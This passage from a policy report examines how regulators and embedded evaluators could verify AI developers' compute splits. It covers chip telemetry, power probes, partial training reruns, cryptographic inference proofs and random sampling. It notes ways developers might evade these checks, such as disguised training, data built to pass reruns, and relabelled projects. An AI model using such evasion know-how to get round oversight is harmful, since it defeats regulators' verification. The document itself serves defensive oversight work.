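Two studies from 2026 tested whether training can be told apart from other work, the distinction that matters more for a compute split. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Its classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying training, missing about 1% of training runs and wrongly labelling about 3% of the other runs as training.

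In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a single Nvidia H200 with a probe clamped around its power cables. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by the chip's quieter power signal during the step that changes the model's parameters.

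The built-in readings cost almost nothing to collect, but they pass through software that the chip's operator controls, so a regulator would need protection against false readings. An external probe avoids that problem but requires access to the building and the machines. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on a large cluster.

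Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead a cloud company to report an innocent customer. Errors matter less when estimating a split, because a few wrong labels change the total only slightly. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, a fleet that used 40% of its chip time for training would appear to use 41.4%, and a fleet that used 10% would appear to use 12.6%. A regulator that knew the error rates could correct for them, although rates measured in a study may not apply to a company's real workloads.

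Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for a compute split than these errors. A classifier would probably label the chips that generate the model's attempts as inference, while the proposed reporting form would count them toward the training run. For Olmo 3's larger Think model, those chips accounted for 71% of the hours in the final reinforcement learning. An inspector could try to use network records to link them to the chips that update the model, which have to send them the new parameters for the next attempts.

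Network records would also help to separate customers' use from internal inference, since customers' requests usually come from outside the company. Customers' bills are useful evidence too. If they cover 60% of the tokens that a group of servers processed, the other 40% went to free users or to the company's own work, and the request logs should show which.

None of these methods is certain to catch a developer that wants to deceive. Both 2026 studies found that some disguised training was harder to detect, although disguising training usually slows it down. Signals like these are more useful for testing a company's own account of how it uses its chips than for working out a split from scratch.

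### Methods designed for international agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to check on each other, possibly against determined attempts to cheat. Baker and colleagues studied how they could do this for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They separate checking the uses that a developer declares from checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Their report, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, describes six layers of verification:

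- security features in AI chips, which could record what the chips do
- network taps, which intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, together with checks that declared work is reproducible
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The layers are largely independent, so evidence from one could expose a gap in another. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the closest to ready because they need little new technology. They could also help establish what a workload is for, which staff know and a sensor cannot measure. But they depend on how many people know about a violation and whether those people will talk. Baker and colleagues think that, without substantial further research, cheats will probably be able to get around the technical layers.

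A national regulator can check a company more easily than one state can check another. The regulator can demand records, question staff under penalty of law and compare the company's figures with its suppliers'. It may therefore get useful results from methods that would not be secure enough for a treaty.

Rerunning part of a training run is one way to check declared work. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters and the developer keeps enough records to prove how it produced them. In outline, an inspection would go like this:

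1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and records the data and settings it used between them.
2. The inspector chooses one interval at random after the run.
3. A computer that the inspector trusts loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training for that interval.
4. The inspector compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

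If the two match closely, the developer probably did the work it recorded, and the inspector can calculate how many operations that work took. The match may not be exact, because large parallel computations can give slightly different results each time.

Repeating a small part of the run would cost the inspector little. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation, so repeating 0.1% of it would take about 8,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 at $2 an hour. Setting up a secure computer that both sides trust would probably be harder than paying for the chip time.

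A successful rerun shows that the developer could have done the declared work, but not that it declared all of its work, so Baker and colleagues would combine reruns with measurements of the whole data centre. If the declared work accounted for 70% of the compute that the sensors indicate, the developer would have to explain the rest. They also point out that someone might design data or code to pass a partial rerun, and that researchers still need tests to detect this.

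Experiments would be harder to rerun than final training runs, because a company may not keep checkpoints from trial runs and failures. Work that feeds into a model indirectly is also hard to check. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists research questions that include how to extend compute accounting to synthetic data and to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Synthetic data can be a large part of a project, as it was for Olmo 3.

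*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining network taps, repeated computation and accounting for the available hardware. The captured data could identify each forward pass (the calculation a model performs to produce an output) and link it to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. This record of inference would be much more detailed than a cloud bill, but it would also contain confidential information that the system would have to keep from leaking.

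Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators currently rely on developers' own reports to enforce compute thresholds, because there is no established technical method for verifying training. They argue that cryptography could provide one.

### What FlashProve proves

Cryptographic checks on inference are further along. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype released on 2 November. It lets someone outside a company confirm which model produced a particular reply.

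The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters. For a given reply, it produces a proof that a model with this fingerprint generated it. The recipient can check the proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the proof reveals nothing about the parameters, so companies could use the method without exposing their models.

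Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Handling requests in batches, a single H100 produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in roughly nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* had also described proving a model's version as feasible with current methods.

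FlashProve alone cannot verify a compute split. It can show which model produced a reply, but not which person or agent requested it, so it cannot distinguish a customer's question from a step in the company's own research. It does not cover training, and it provides no evidence about chips for which the company produces no proofs.

Even so, proofs of inference could be useful to a regulator. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, one use Anthropic suggests is confirming that hardware is serving inference, in support of rules on the pace of AI development. If a company proved that a cluster had produced nearly as much text as its chips could manage, there would be little capacity left for training. An inspector would still need a reliable estimate of how much text the chips could produce. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*,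 similarly argues that checks on inference need additional measures to account for undeclared computation.

Another limit is the compute needed to produce proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A company could not do this for every reply, but proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to its inference compute, if the replies were of typical length. FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has replied, so a regulator could choose the sample later, as long as the company had kept the requests and published its fingerprint in advance.

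The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is enough for a short answer. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a research agent may work for hours. Anthropic used the formal proof language Lean to check the protocol's main security properties. But Pogorelec notes that the company does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match, so people still have to compare them.

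### Sixty random checks

An inspector can find out whether a company's labels are reliable by checking a random sample of the chip-hours in its log. If 5% of the chip-hours have the wrong label, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones are all labeled correctly is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The table gives the chances for other cases.

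| Share of chip-hours mislabelled | 30 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed depends on how small an error the inspector wants to find and hardly at all on the size of the company, so a developer with a billion chip-hours needs about as many checks as one with a million.

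The inspector has to sample chip-hours rather than runs. If one mislabelled run among the 3,534 in Kyutai's Moshi logs had used 5% of the compute, a random sample of 60 runs would have had a 1.7% chance of including it, while checking the runs behind 60 random chip-hours would have had a 95% chance.

Each check also has to be reliable. If an inspector recognises a wrong label only 70% of the time, the chance of finding an error in the 5% case falls from 95% to 88%. This matters little for activity, which the code and job records usually make clear, but more for purpose, where the evidence is less clear.

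A job missing from the log is harder to detect, because no sample from the log can include it. An inspector could instead sample from suppliers' billing records. The cloud company would pick a random chip and hour it had billed the developer for, and the developer would have to produce the matching job, whose label the inspector could also check. If 5% of the billed hours had no entry in the log, 60 draws would again have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

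Checking 60 labels gives only a rough estimate of how common errors are. If three of the 60 are wrong, the best estimate is that 5% of chip-hours are mislabelled, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. If all 60 are right, the inspector can be about 95% confident that the true mislabelled share is below 5%. That may be precise enough for checking an internal inference share of 22%, but it would be too imprecise for a safety research share of 5%. To check the safety share, an inspector would want a separate, larger sample of the jobs labelled as safety.

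### Why purpose needs human judgement

Two reinforcement learning runs, one to teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and the other to teach it to write better code, might use the same number of chips for the same length of time. Their power use and network traffic could be almost identical, and a rerun would confirm that both took place. To find out what each run was for, someone has to look at the tasks and talk to the people who chose them.

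For most projects, the useful evidence would be the original proposal, the compute request, the results and how the company used them. Evidence of that use may take months to appear. For example, a team might start an experiment to study deception and later find that it improves the company's main product. Reviewers could return to some of the sampled projects after six months and check whether the original label still fits.

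Sampling works well against large-scale relabelling. In the earlier example of a developer that relabelled capability research to reach a 20% safety target, the relabelled work would make up 26% of all compute outside capability research. Of the 30 project descriptions that Dean and Larsen want companies to publish, about eight would probably cover relabelled work. Readers would be almost certain to see some of these, but would have to recognise from a description that the work also made models more capable.

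Reasonable reviewers will sometimes disagree about how to label a project, even with full access to it. One way to handle this is to have two people label each sampled project independently and publish how often they agree. Suppose reviewers examine 60 chip-hours of research, both label three of them as safety research, and disagree about another two. The safety share is then between 5% and 8%, depending on how they resolve the disputed cases, before allowing for sampling error.

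An AI system like the one Anthropic used to examine its research tasks could label every project, so that people would have to check only a sample. But it would rely largely on documents written by the company's staff, who might describe projects differently once the labels had consequences. Interviews would help, as would protecting employees who report false labels.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

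Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes this kind of review more practical. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

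It is unclear whether these arrangements include records of compute use. Many employees at a large developer probably see only their own team's jobs, so access similar to an employee's would not automatically cover the whole fleet. Anthropic has said it plans for evaluators inside the company to monitor measurements like its compute allocation, which they could hardly do without the underlying records. At OpenAI, access to these records depends on the scope of each agreement.

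The evaluators may also be unable to publish totals, because both companies could treat the size of their fleets as confidential and redact it. A review could still be useful without the totals. METR could, for example, report that Anthropic's published safety share was within one percentage point of its own estimate. It would also need to say whether it chose the sample itself and whether anyone refused it access to a project.

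Staff time need not be a serious obstacle. If each project took half a day to review, six people could check 60 projects in a week. Because METR works at both companies, it could also compare how they define safety research, which readers could not do from the percentages alone.

Evaluators would still need help from outside the company to check the total, because they can see only the records it keeps or shows them. A regulator could obtain billing records from the suppliers and give the evaluators a list of chip-hours to match with jobs. The evaluators could then check independently whether the company's records are complete, without the suppliers needing to see the developer's code.

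| Claim | Evidence | Who could check it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute bill is complete | Contracts, invoices and payments | Financial auditors | Routine for audited annual accounts |
| The log covers all rented chips | Cloud billing records, matched with jobs | A regulator, with help from suppliers and evaluators | Records exist, but a regulator would have to combine them |
| No chips did undeclared work | Power readings, network taps and other sensors | Inspectors with access to data centres | Meters exist, but interpreting them needs more research |
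| A workload was training or inference | Job logs, chip readings and power probes | Cloud companies or inspectors | 97% to 98% accuracy in studies, with uncertain results at full scale |
| Declared training took place | Checkpoints and data for a partial rerun | Inspectors with a trusted computer | Still under development, especially against deliberate cheating |
| A particular model wrote a reply | A published fingerprint and a cryptographic proof | Anyone with the fingerprint and the proof | Prototype, for short requests |
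| Inference served customers or internal users | Request logs and customers' bills | Auditors or embedded evaluators | Possible now if the company gives access |
| Work was for safety or capability research | Project records and interviews, for a random sample | Embedded evaluators or a regulator's staff | Possible now with access, but reviewers may disagree |
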